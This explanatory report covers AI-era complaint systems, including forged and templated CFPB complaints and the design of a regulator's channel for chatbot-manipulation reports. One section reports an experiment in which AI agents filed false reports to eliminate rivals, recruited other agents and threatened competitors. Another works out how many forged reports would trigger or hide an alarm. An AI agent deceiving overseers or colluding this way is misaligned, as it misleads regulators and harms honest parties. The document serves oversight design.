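Companies are beginning to deploy AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, in competition with other companies' agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that such agents could become a valuable source of incident reports, because they would see what other agents do when no human is watching. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could use a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents, and that agents are getting better at writing convincing false reports.

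Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested how agents behave when they can report one another. They built three simulated settings in which agents compete:

- **Social media marketing.** Agents write posts to promote products, and simulated users vote for the ones they like.
- **Chatbot services.** Two chatbots answer the same request, and the one that simulated users prefer wins.
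- **Fishing.** Agents share a lake, and if they catch too much, the fish die out.

Each setting had rules based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Every agent could report a rival for breaking them. In the first version of the experiment, a single report immediately removed the rival from the simulation.

Half of the agents in each run were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of these by giving a language model extra training on harmful material from unrelated fields, such as bad advice and insecure code. The good agents got the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. Neither group had any training in filing reports.

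In the marketing and chatbot settings, a much larger share of the bad agents' reports were false. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with a different model, most of the bad agents' reports in those two settings were false. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they were using reports to eliminate competitors, and a few tried to recruit other agents to file reports or threatened rivals. As a result, the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones.

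In the fishing setting, the same bad agents reported mostly accurately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A chatbot gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, but an agent that fishes is worse off when another agent overfishes, so it has a reason to report the real culprit. The explanation is plausible, and it implies that a competitor's report deserves more trust when the alleged misconduct hurts the competitor too. Manipulation by a companion chatbot hurts its users and may well profit the company, so a rival has little reason to report accurately who is doing it.

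Other bad agents were given instructions but no harmful training. When they were told to win at all costs, with no mention of abusing reports, false reports rose modestly in the marketing and chatbot settings. In the fishing setting, agents with the same instructions filed so many false reports that most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

These results are weak evidence of how common such behaviour will be, since Ye and Steinhardt decided that half the agents would be bad. They also relied on an AI judge to identify false reports, and it tended to miss violations, so some "false" reports were probably true. And no regulator removes a product from the market after one complaint. The experiment resembles the copyright notices more than VAERS, because in both the experiment and the notices, a report brought an immediate reward and nobody checked it first.

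### How many forged reports it takes

In the invented example, the regulator uses the count version of the test by Dai and colleagues, with a factor of 1.5, five products and an error level of 5%. Suppose staff count the 100 identical reports about Chatbot K as one. That leaves 901 reports, 141 of them about K, and we assume all of these are honest. K's share is 15.6%, slightly above the 15% limit, but the threshold at 901 reports is about 202, so K is 61 reports short and the test raises no alarm.

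A competitor who wants to set it off has to close that gap. Each forged report adds one to K's count, but it also adds one to the total, which raises the threshold by about 0.19. The gap therefore shrinks by about 0.81 per forgery, and 61 ÷ 0.81 is about 75. The full formula confirms it:

1. With 75 forged reports, the channel has 976 reports, and 216 of them are about K.
2. The expected count at the limit is 976 × 0.15 = 146.4.
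3. The margin for luck is 69.5.
4. The threshold is 146.4 + 69.5 = 215.9, so 216 reports raise a false alarm.

K would stay just below the threshold with 74 forgeries. If the 100 identical reports were forged, the 99 extra copies would have been more than enough to cause the alarm the regulator saw.

Six fake reviews added to a hotel's 24 other bad ones increase the number of bad reviews by 25%. The same increase would give K about 35 forged reports, less than half the number needed for a false alarm. But the hotel data are from 2011, when somebody had to write each fake by hand.

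A forger who acts early also needs far fewer reports, because the margin for luck is small in absolute terms when the channel has few reports:

| Honest reports received so far | Of these, about K | Forged reports needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 100 | 16 | 28 |
| 400 | 63 | 52 |
| 901 | 141 | 75 |

If the first six reports a new channel receives are all about K, the alarm goes off. This is extremely unlikely to happen by chance if a product is within the limit, so the test rightly counts it as strong evidence. But one person with six email addresses could easily file all six reports.

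Now suppose instead that all 240 reports about K are genuine, and that K's company wants to hide them. It can file forged complaints about its rivals, which raise the threshold without changing K's count. With 106 forgeries, the channel has 1,106 reports, the expected count at the limit is 165.9 and the margin is 74.1. The threshold is then just above 240, so K is not flagged. A careful forger would send 110. Spread over the four rivals, these would increase their complaints by about 14%, which few people would notice.

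But the company has to start early, because forgeries are useless once the alarm goes off, at around the 600th report. Hiding also takes more forgeries as time goes on. If K kept drawing 24% of the honest reports for a second quarter, the company would need about 457 forgeries in total, and in the long run about 600 for every 1,000 honest reports.

Relabelling complaints takes much less effort. If the regulator let companies return complaints as suspected fraud and then left those out of the count, as the CFPB's public database does, K's company would need to remove only 25 of its 240 reports, or about 10%. The channel would then have 975 reports, 215 of them about K, just under the threshold of 215.7. In 2025, companies returned 8% of their complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud.

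## Finding copied and machine-written complaints

The 100 identical reports about Chatbot K are a made-up example, but the CFPB has the same problem on a much larger scale. It received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 994,000 in 2021 and 3,187,900 in 2024. In 2025 it received 6,635,400, and 88% of them were about credit reporting.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) blames a rise in complaints on credit repair firms, social media personalities who give credit advice, and language models and AI agents that make it easy to file. It also found that more people were complaining, more of them were complaining again, and they were filing more complaints in one sitting. In June 2026 the CFPB said it could not rely on its complaint data to reflect consumers' actual experiences until it fixed these problems.

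The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which advocates for low-income consumers, disputes this account. It cites a 2012 FTC finding that one in five consumers had errors in their credit reports. Tens of millions of people therefore have something to complain about, and a small increase in the share who complain would produce a huge spike. It adds that companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties, but that figure counts only the complaints that companies noticed or chose to label. The argument about errors is stronger, but it doesn't explain why so many more people complained. The wording of the complaints partly explains the increase.

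### Credit repair mills

Credit repair firms charge customers to remove bad entries from their credit reports. This is legitimate when the entries are wrong, but some firms also dispute accurate entries, or falsely blame them on identity theft, until the credit bureau deletes them. Fraud specialists call this credit washing. False identity theft claims are attractive because US law requires a bureau to block an entry within four business days of receiving an identity theft report.

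In August 2026 the FTC won a court order against Credit Glory, a network of credit repair companies that had allegedly taken in nearly $200 million. According to MyChesCo's *FTC Wins Court Freeze on Alleged $200 Million Credit Scheme*, the agency alleges that the network sometimes filed false identity theft reports without its customers' knowledge. Sellers on Etsy and Gumroad offer ready-made dispute letters for $5 to $15, which customers send in themselves. Many of these customers probably believe the method is legal, so an honest person can send a copied letter.

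### McKenna's study of 3.8 million complaints

The most detailed analysis of the copying comes from Frank McKenna, a fraud specialist who runs the blog FrankonFraud and who did the study with Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, compared every published complaint narrative, meaning the complainant's own account, with every other one:

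1. **Collecting.** The public database held 17.1 million complaints up to 27 July 2026. Of these, 3,837,184 had a published narrative.
2. **Normalising.** Software changed all text to lower case, removed extra spaces, and replaced dates, sums of money, other numbers and the CFPB's redactions with fixed placeholders. It left wording, spelling and grammar alone. Two copies of a letter therefore match even if one customer owes $300 and the other $9,000.
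3. **Exact matching.** The software grouped narratives whose normalised text was identical.
4. **Approximate matching.** McKenna set aside narratives under 200 characters, because short notes can match innocently. Comparing the remaining 3,389,410 pair by pair would take 5.7 trillion comparisons. The software used minhash instead, a technique that gives each text a short fingerprint, so that similar texts probably share part of it. It then checked 738,823 likely pairs in full and linked those with at least 82% of their characters in common. Linked complaints form a template family, a group whose wording derives from one source text.
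5. **Three states and three dates.** McKenna called a family strong only if its complaints came from at least three states on at least three dates, which one person refiling the same letter would not produce.

| Group | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of at least one other complaint | 1,649,243 | 43.0% of all narratives |
| Members of any template family | 2,057,386 | 60.7% of narratives with 200 or more characters |
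| Members of a strong family | 1,328,263 | 39.2% of narratives with 200 or more characters |
| Members of the 204 largest families | 886,847 | 23.1% of all narratives |

The share of exact copies rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 59.3% in 2025. Chance cannot explain this, since McKenna put the odds of a second person independently writing the same average-length narrative at about 1 in 10^707.

The 43% figure is still a poor measure of organised copying because the CFPB's form lets a person complain about up to four companies in one submission, and each company counts as a separate complaint. Someone who writes an original account of a real error and files it against all three big credit bureaus produces three exact copies. Strong families, which largely avoid this problem, made up 54.2% of the longer narratives in 2025, so different people still shared text in more than half of them.

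McKenna also found that companies gave non-monetary relief, such as a corrected or deleted entry, in 45.8% of strong-family complaints and 20.6% of the others. McKenna takes this as evidence that templates work, but the two groups are not comparable, since 90% of the strong-family complaints named one of the three big bureaus and only 40% of the others did. If the wording made no difference, and complaints won relief 40% of the time against the bureaus and 15% of the time against other companies, the mix of companies alone would produce relief rates of 37.5% and 25%, which is about half the gap. The 40% is the 2025 average for credit reporting complaints, and the 15% is a rough guess. The other half of the gap may be a real advantage of templates, or the bureaus may find it cheaper to delete an entry than to investigate it.

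The main limit of the study, which McKenna acknowledges, is that shared text proves that complaints have a common source but not that they are false. In January 2025 the CFPB took action against Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App. A complaint template about Cash App appeared the same day, and people filed 9,793 copies the next day. An influencer had sold such templates for $77 to $87, falsely promising automatic payouts. Yet some buyers had presumably lost money on Cash App, so their copied complaints were true.

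The study's web search for the 150 most copied letters found a public source for only 30 and no trace of 107. Those 107 could have come from private software or from a firm that wrote them for its clients. McKenna's blog post about the study, *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (FrankonFraud), therefore goes too far when it attributes the copies to templates that consumers bought or downloaded.

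The study also covers only 22% of complaints, because most complainants did not publish a narrative. It leaves out complaints that companies returned to the CFPB as suspected fraud. Outsiders will not be able to repeat the study for future years, because the CFPB plans to stop publishing narratives (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*).

### How rewriting defeats text matching

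Exact matching is easy to evade. McKenna's largest family contains 93,287 complaints in 32,617 different wordings, because software inserted each customer's list of accounts into a fixed letter. In a family of 9,617 identity theft letters, 9,345 had unique wording. Approximate matching still grouped them because most of the characters stayed the same. Another program replaced words with synonyms and made one letter nearly nonsensical, with debts that "connect with no exchanges acquiring any possession of goods".

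A language model can rewrite a letter completely and still produce fluent English. Suppose two reports about Chatbot K read "It begged me to stay every time I said goodnight" and "Whenever I tried to log off, my companion pleaded with me". They could come from two users or from one forger with a chatbot, and text matching would not link them. A program that compared meanings would link them, but it would also link any two strangers with the same experience. Independent reports of the same experience are the best evidence a complaint channel can get, and a regulator that merged reports with similar meanings would lose that evidence.

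Looking for machine-written text does not solve this either, because so many people now use AI to write. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of AI-assisted text in 687,241 complaints to the CFPB, using a statistical method that does not label individual complaints. The estimate was 1.5% before ChatGPT, which reflects the method's false positives, and rose to 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% in August 2024. The slowdown may mean that most people who wanted to use AI were already doing so, or that newer models had become harder to detect. Much better models have appeared since, so the true share today is probably higher.

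In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) counted only the complaints that a detection program scored as at least 99% likely to be AI-written. In March 2024, 9.8% of complaints met that threshold. A threshold this strict misses text that a person wrote and a chatbot only polished, so a lower figure is expected.

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to as many as 35% of the replies to its initial assessments. Australia's equivalent body received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, and reported that people were increasingly using AI to write them, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*.

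Some of this text comes from mills that mass-produce letters. People filed one letter 5,097 times, word for word. It opens "In the quiet humdrum of everyday life" and reads like a novel. The estimates by Liang and Shin and their colleagues may therefore count some mass-produced letters as ordinary people using a chatbot. Few senders leave obvious signs that they used a chatbot. McKenna found only 103 narratives that still contained the chatbot's opening line, such as "Sure, I can help you with that."

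A regulator that rejected AI-written complaints would also hurt honest people. In the data that Shin and colleagues analysed, 49.3% of complaints likely to be AI-written won some relief, against 39.9% of those likely to be human-written. After adjusting for who uses AI and what they complain about, Shin and colleagues estimated that AI help raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. AI use was at first most common in areas where many residents speak a language other than English at home.

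A firm could have granted relief because the AI had added convincing claims, so Shin and colleagues also ran experiments with 1,010 people who acted as complaint handlers. They had ChatGPT improve the clarity, coherence or professional tone of real complaints without changing the facts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to offer compensation. The edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher in two experiments and 0.17 points higher in a third, where the edited and unedited versions were the same length. These effects are small and the decisions were imaginary, but they show that people with a valid complaint gain something from better writing.

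AI also adds false claims to complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service has received complaints that cite invented laws and past decisions. Some paid representatives have also sent it about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. An invented law in a complaint about a chatbot is little evidence of whether the chatbot manipulated the sender, so staff should check the account of events separately from the legal argument.

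### Timing, location, account links and payment trails

Copied complaints have more in common than their wording, which is the easiest part to change. A regulator that runs its own form can also see when and where each complaint was sent from.

Copies often arrive in bursts. One dispute letter based on a 1926 court case circulated for about 20 years with little effect. Its use spread after a TikTok video in November 2024 and a post in a paid online community in January 2025. McKenna counted 28,263 complaints that used its wording in 2025, with a peak of 686 in one day. But news stories also cause bursts, as they did with the nappy-rash complaints, and a careful mill avoids bursts by filing steadily. In one part of Fort Worth, Texas, someone filed copies of the same letter every month for 19 months.

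**Location.** That part of Fort Worth, postal area 76123, produced 12 exact copies for every 100 residents, 23 times the national rate. Six postal areas in El Paso account for about one in seven copies of the most common letter. A high number of complaints is weak evidence by itself, because a poor area may have more genuine credit problems. Many copies of one letter from a few streets are stronger evidence, although a church or a tenants' group could also produce them. A forger can hide their location with software that routes the connection through another city.

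**Account links.** Several complaints may share a phone number, a device or an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The CFPB's public data contain none of these details, and McKenna urges the agency to use its own records. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2026), the credit bureaus' trade body, asked the CFPB to monitor or restrict IP addresses and to limit complaints per phone number. It suggested a registration scheme for organisations with good reason to file for many people.

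The National Consumer Law Center replied that limits on IP addresses would shut out people who complain from libraries, legal aid offices and domestic violence shelters. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection company, warned that limits on phone numbers would hurt low-income households in which several adults share a phone. Both objections are to blocking complaints, and they are much weaker if a shared IP address or phone number only prompts staff to look more closely.

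Payment records can connect complaints that share no words, phone number or city, because people who sell letters or file complaints for clients get paid. These records are the hardest evidence to fake, but a regulator usually needs legal powers and months of work to get them. They also don't help identify a competitor whose own staff forge complaints.

A forger can use a language model to write the 75 or so different reports needed for a false alarm about Chatbot K at almost no cost. To pass the other checks, the forger would also need 75 phone numbers and internet connections in plausible places, and would have to spread the reports over weeks. A serious competitor could manage this, so these checks make forgery harder but don't rule it out.

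### Deleting, capping, down-weighting or collapsing copies

Once staff have found a template family, they must decide how much it should count. They can delete all the copies, collapse them into one report, cap the number that count, or give each copy a lower weight. The table shows the result of each method for the 100 identical reports about K, using the count version of the sequential test with the same settings as before.

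| Treatment of the 100 copies | Reports about K, out of all reports | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them all | 240 of 1,000 | 220 | Yes |
| Count each as half a report | 190 of 950 | 211 | No |
| Count at most ten | 150 of 910 | 204 | No |
| Collapse them into one | 141 of 901 | 202 | No |
| Delete them all | 140 of 900 | 202 | No |

Deleting every complaint that has a copy is the most dangerous method, even though it gives almost the same count as collapsing the copies into one. If the regulator deleted them, K's company could erase genuine complaints by filing each of them a second time. Collapsing prevents this because it always keeps one report.

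A competitor could easily exploit a cap of ten by writing eight letters and sending each ten times. All 80 reports would count, more than enough for a false alarm. If staff collapsed copies into a single report, the competitor would need a different text for every report. Down-weighting copies avoids a sharp cut-off, but the weight is a guess. Counting each copy as half a report amounts to assuming that half the copies come from separate people with a real complaint, and staff usually don't know whether that is true.

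Collapsing is therefore the best default for a statistical alarm. The regulator has to apply it to all five chatbots, since copies of complaints about K's rivals would otherwise raise the threshold and protect K. The regulator should also set the matching rule before looking at the counts, because staff who can choose between 80% and 85% similarity afterwards can control whether the alarm goes off.

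But collapsing identical reports into one can produce the opposite error. Suppose the 100 identical reports came from real members of a support group for former users of K. One member wrote a letter, the others recognised their own experience in it, and each sent it in. All 240 reports about K are then genuine, but the regulator has counted 100 harmed people as one, so the alarm disappears and nobody investigates.

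People may share letters because they write poorly, feel ashamed of what happened, or trust a text that someone else has checked. The FTC publishes a sample letter for disputing credit report errors, and McKenna found 2,572 complaints that used it with the word "dispute" changed to "delete". Text matching also catches a support group that openly shares a letter more easily than a forger who has a chatbot rewrite each copy, so relying on it can penalize the honest group and miss the forger.

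Counting all 100 letters in full can also mislead, because a support group encourages people to complain who would otherwise have stayed silent. If 5% of harmed users normally complain, 100 harmed people would have sent about five reports on their own, and K would have had 145 reports out of 905, still well below the threshold. The letters are strong evidence that K harmed 100 people but weak evidence that it harms its users more often than its rivals do, because the rivals' former users may have no support group.

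The regulator should therefore keep two counts, one with copies collapsed and one with a report for each separate person. The two counts give different results for K, and the alarm depends on how many of the 100 senders are real. If at least 76 are separate people with their own complaints, K has 216 reports out of 976 and just reaches the threshold. Even if fewer are, several dozen people who each confirm that K manipulated them would be reason enough to investigate, whatever the result of the statistical test.

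## Deciding who may complain and what proof to ask for

Staff can tell whether 100 different people sent the identical letters about Chatbot K only if the complaint form collected information that distinguishes one person from another. Any requirement to provide such information keeps out some forged reports but also deters some people with genuine complaints.

AI has increased the pressure to add requirements. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for public services where AI use had led to more or longer requests, a problem they call agentic flooding. They used a language model to help scan 12 countries and found 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, including 10 cases about regulatory complaints and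 reporting. In most cases the senders were ordinary people acting in good faith, and only a few involved organised campaigns. Because the study relies on other people's judgement of the cause, it cannot show how much of each surge was due to AI.

Governments have often responded to surges by making a service harder to use, through fees, in-person appointments, limits on how often someone may apply, or the closure of online forms. Schmitz and colleagues expect this to work against flooding too, but warn that such barriers mostly deter poorer people and those who struggle with computers. Authorities had already added a barrier in 14 of the 84 cases, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests.

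Another reason to avoid fees is that they would exclude poorer victims from the complaint counts, which are used as evidence. Long forms are hardly better, since an AI agent can fill one in while a distressed person may give up. A good requirement is easy to meet once but hard to meet 75 times, about the number of forged reports that could set off a false alarm about K.

### Anonymous reports

Victims of a companion chatbot often have something they would rather hide, such as a romance with software or messages they sent while suicidal. Some will never complain under their own name. But staff cannot ask anonymous complainants follow-up questions or tell six of them from one person with six email addresses.

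Most existing channels for AI problems do not allow anonymity. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases, and found that only three did. The European Union has three channels for breaches of its AI Act, and only one of them is anonymous:

| EU channel | Who may use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
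| AI Act Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers or deployers of AI systems that the EU's AI Office alone supervises | No |
| AI Act Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to an AI provider or deployer | Violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust | Yes |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build a system on someone else's general-purpose model | Breaches of the duties in Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No, and the complainant must sign the form |

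A chatbot user would need the complaint tool. It is based on Article 85 of the Act, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain, even if they are not the victim. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged breach in detail. They may write in any official EU language, and supporting documents are optional. The European Commission treats the complaints as confidential.

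The tool's scope is harder to work out. The AI Office has sole charge mainly of systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. A complaint about ChatGPT would therefore probably belong there, while one about a small companion app that runs on a licensed model would go to a national authority. Few users know whose model their companion app runs on. The AI Office tells people when a complaint falls outside its remit and, with their consent, may refer it to the national market surveillance authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights.

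The downstream channel has the strictest requirements. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company must explain why it qualifies and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. That is reasonable for a business with lawyers, but it would be too much to ask of a widower whose AI companion keeps him from cancelling.

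An employee who knows that a companion app is testing ways to keep users from leaving can thus report it anonymously, but a user who fell for the tactic cannot. This makes some sense, because the employee could lose their job and an internal document can often be checked without knowing who sent it.

Confidentiality is a compromise in which the administrator knows who complained but the company does not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives the example of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs this system for the US aviation regulator and collects confidential reports of safety incidents. A chatbot regulator could offer the same protection, but would have to keep the names secure.

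### Identity checks

In June 2026 the CFPB announced that people who create an online account must now confirm an email address and a mobile phone number. It also plans to validate postal addresses when someone submits a complaint. The CFPB argues that abuse of the process delays legitimate complaints, and that companies need to know they are replying to their own customer.

The second reason matters to a bank, whose reply may contain account details, but much less to a regulator that wants to count harms, because the regulator need not send the complaint to the chatbot company. The first reason applies to both. A phone check makes it harder for one person to file under dozens of email addresses, but it also shuts out people without a phone of their own, including some children and anyone whose partner controls the phone. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer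 Complaint System* (2026) reports the National Consumer Law Center's concern that the extra steps will lead some people to abandon their complaints.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend linking the most exposed services to a national digital identity, which over 100 jurisdictions already have in some form. The administrator could then limit each person to one complaint about a product per quarter without checking by hand. Some systems can do this without revealing a name. For example, Germany's electronic identity card can give each website its own fixed pseudonym for the card, so staff could recognise a repeat complainant without knowing who they are. People without a card would still need another way to complain, such as by letter or at an advice centre.

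### Proof of use

Expedia took hotel reviews only from its own customers. A regulator could similarly take complaints about an AI product only from its users, and ask them for proof such as a subscription receipt, an account confirmation email, or a code from the app's settings page.

Requiring complainants to prove they have an account would stop people who have never opened the app, but a free chatbot account takes a minute to create. The proof is more useful if the account must be at least a month old, since a forger would then have to prepare accounts in advance. A receipt for a paid subscription is stronger proof, but requiring one excludes everyone on the free version. Any proof-of-use requirement also excludes people who deleted their account to break the habit and relatives who never had one.

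### Transcripts

A transcript is the most useful thing a complainant can send, because a chatbot manipulates people through words. It lets staff read what the chatbot wrote without relying on the user's memory. But anyone can edit a screenshot or ask another chatbot to write a convincing conversation.

A digital signature would solve much of this problem. The company's server would compute a code from the conversation's text, the date, the model version and a secret key, and attach it to the copy the user can download. Anyone could check the code with a matching public key, and the check would fail if somebody had changed even a single character. Chatbot companies generally don't sign the records they let users export, so a regulator would have to require them to.

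Provider confirmation is simpler than signatures. Staff send the transcript to the company, which checks it against its own logs and answers yes or no. But the company learns who complained, and it can deny that the conversation took place or claim to have deleted the record. A signature commits the company to the transcript before anyone complains, and the company need not know that a complaint exists.

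With either method, a competitor trying to sabotage K would have to get it to produce manipulative replies before filing a report with a signed transcript. If K does so readily, the report contains real evidence. But someone could still ask K to play a jealous lover and submit only the jealous replies, so staff would need the earlier part of the conversation and any instructions the user had given K.

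Asking for signed transcripts puts privacy at risk. Conversations with an AI companion contain sexual and medical details, and often the secrets of people who never agreed to be included. A signature makes a leak worse because the victim can no longer plausibly claim that the text is fake. Many email servers already sign outgoing messages, and in 2016 security researchers used those signatures to verify some of the emails that WikiLeaks had published from the account of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman.

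Signing each message separately would let users protect their privacy by submitting only some messages, but they could also leave out the request that prompted the replies. It makes sense to accept an excerpt at first, and to collect the whole conversation only if the regulator opens an investigation and the user agrees.

Some evidence is illegal to send. Even possessing sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, can be a crime, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. Their form asks about such material first and directs anyone reporting it to the appropriate authorities, so that nobody uploads it.

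Requiring a transcript from everyone would be a mistake, because a company could then escape the alarm by deleting its users' chats. In the invented example, suppose K deletes conversations after a week while its four rivals keep them. Perhaps 30% of the people who complain about K could then attach a transcript, compared with 80% of the others. Even if all 1,000 reports were genuine, only 72 of the 240 about K would remain, along with 608 of the other 760. K's share would fall from 24% to 10.6%, almost exactly its base share.

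### Relatives, charities and lawyers

The law that created the CFPB defines a consumer as an individual or an agent, trustee or representative who acts for an individual, so the agency has to take complaints from third parties. Since 2026 the agency has stressed on its complaint form that third parties must disclose their involvement, and the form offers new categories for their relationship to the customer. The CFPB is mainly worried about credit repair firms. It is also preparing guidance for adult children who help ageing parents and for spouses of members of the armed forces.

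The CFPB lets companies return complaints from unauthorised third parties. A similar rule for chatbots would exclude some of the best witnesses. A man who believes that ChatGPT has revealed his divine mission will not sign a form authorising his mother to complain. The regulator should accept her report without his signature, but it should not pass his name to the company or treat her account of his private conversations as if it came from him.

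Disclosure takes honest relatives almost no effort and gives staff a lot of information. Qi and colleagues could remove the lawyers' reports from the tenofovir data only because the FDA's form records the filer's occupation. A regulator that banned law firms from filing would lose their true reports and might push them to file in their clients' names.

Third-party reports can lead to double counting, because a mother, a sister and a friend may all write about the same man. The form should ask for a few details about the affected person, such as age group, region and the month when the trouble began, so staff can spot likely repeats. A charity could give each client a code and use it in every report about that client.

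### Warnings and attestation

On 4 February 2026 the CFPB added warning notices before its complaint form, and statements that people must accept to continue. According to *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, a note by the law firm Cooley, people must attest that their information is true and that they have already disputed the error with the credit bureau. The CFPB had asked for comments on the form in November 2025 and received three, all from industry trade associations. One had suggested a prominent notice at the start of the process, and the new notice largely follows that suggestion.

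The notices concern credit reports, but people see them whatever they are complaining about, including mortgages and debt collection, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026). The groups quoted there call the notices intimidating and the statements legally dubious. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) quotes Erie Meyer, the CFPB's former chief technologist, calling the text "pretty close to gibberish". The CFPB says fictitious claims have overwhelmed the system and distract from legitimate complaints.

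So far the warnings have not reduced the total. American Default's *CFPB Consumer Complaint Volume* gives monthly counts from the agency's public database:

| Month in 2026 | Complaints | Complaints per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 541,194 | 17,458 |
| February (notices from the 4th) | 496,920 | 17,747 |
| March | 614,671 | 19,828 |
| April | 629,075 | 20,969 |
| May | 662,917 | 21,384 |

The apparent dip in February disappears after adjusting for the shorter month. Complaints set a record in May, 60% above May 2025. Evidence from after the June changes is less complete but also suggests a rise. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Complaints* reports that lending complaints rose in the third quarter in every category except student loans. News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) found 29% more complaints over the past year from New York, New Jersey and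 Connecticut, and 17% fewer people getting relief.

These totals cannot show whether the notices deterred genuine complainants. Most complaints concern credit reporting, so a modest fall in complaints from homeowners with a mortgage problem would barely change them. People who file complaints for a living are the most likely to click past a warning. If the notices deterred some homeowners with genuine complaints but no credit repair firms, they made the database less accurate without noticeably reducing the number of complaints.

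An attestation can still be worthwhile if it covers only what the complainant can know. It is fair to ask complainants to sign "I have described what happened as I remember it," but an honest person who is uncertain may refuse to sign a conclusion such as "This product manipulated me." A signed statement also gives the regulator grounds to act if a complaint turns out to be a deliberate lie.

### Contacting the company first

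According to the CFPB's notice, people must first dispute a credit report error with the credit bureau, and may not complain to the agency while the dispute is pending or until 45 days have passed. The agency argues that US credit reporting law sets up a procedure for disputes and that credit repair firms use the complaint portal to bypass it. It is also exploring a new response category that would let the bureaus return complaints from people who did not dispute the error first. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center replies that disputing an error with the bureau triggers certain legal rights, but that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require people to do so before complaining.

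The argument about credit reports does not carry over to chatbots, whichever side is right. A credit bureau has a legal deadline for investigating a dispute, but a chatbot company may never respond to a user who reports a manipulative reply.

CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. On 16 September 2025 its researchers opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin, using software that made the connection appear to come from Ireland. They held one conversation about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily answer, they sometimes added that the answer was for a presentation. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful replies separately through OpenAI's form for EU users. Over the next two weeks they received one answer, after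 seven days, and it did not specify which report it concerned.

The test measured only replies, so OpenAI may have acted on some reports without writing back. All 20 reports came from one account and two conversations, so staff may have handled them as a single case. But a real teenager whom a regulator had told to contact the company first would still have had no reply after those two weeks.

Requiring people to contact the company before complaining would also delay the alarm. If everyone had to wait 45 days to complain, the alarm about K would come in the fifteenth week instead of the eighth, after the quarter had ended. The regulator should instead ask whether the person contacted the company and what happened, and make the question optional.

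### A narrow form or an open one

In March 2026 the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch opened an AI Harms Register for anyone who has experienced harm from AI tools. Its stated purpose is to support campaigns for stronger protection, and varied stories suit that purpose well. The register would be a poor basis for an alarm, because it covers every kind of AI tool and no one knows how many people use them all.

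Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to start with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it after regular reviews. In other fields, overly broad criteria have buried important reports among irrelevant ones. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source form that instead accepts every kind of flaw or incident and sorts the reports with three yes-or-no questions at the start. They reason that a narrow scope loses reports from people who wrongly think their case does not belong.

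For manipulation, the open approach is better for taking in complaints. Victims rarely describe their experience as manipulation, so a form that began by asking "Were you manipulated?" would lose many of them. The narrow definition is better applied later, when staff decide which reports count towards the alarm.

The length of the form is a separate choice. The 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared required between 4 and about 20 fields, and one form had 53 fields in total. Reporters wanted short forms, while the developers who receive reports wanted to know the model, the version, how the person reached it and the location. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows people only the questions that fit their case. It also lets them keep a copy of the report without storing it on a server. Early versions of the form were tested on security researchers, who had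 trouble with unclear terms and missing "unknown" options. A grieving parent will probably need more help than a security researcher. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting.

### Reports from the companies

Bommasani and colleagues also recommend combining voluntary reports from users with mandatory reports from AI developers. This would help a great deal with silent victims, since Anderson's surveys showed that fraud victims complain to the seller far more often than to an official body. A regulator could require each chatbot company to report how many complaints it received about pressure, dependence and deception, along with the dates of its model updates.

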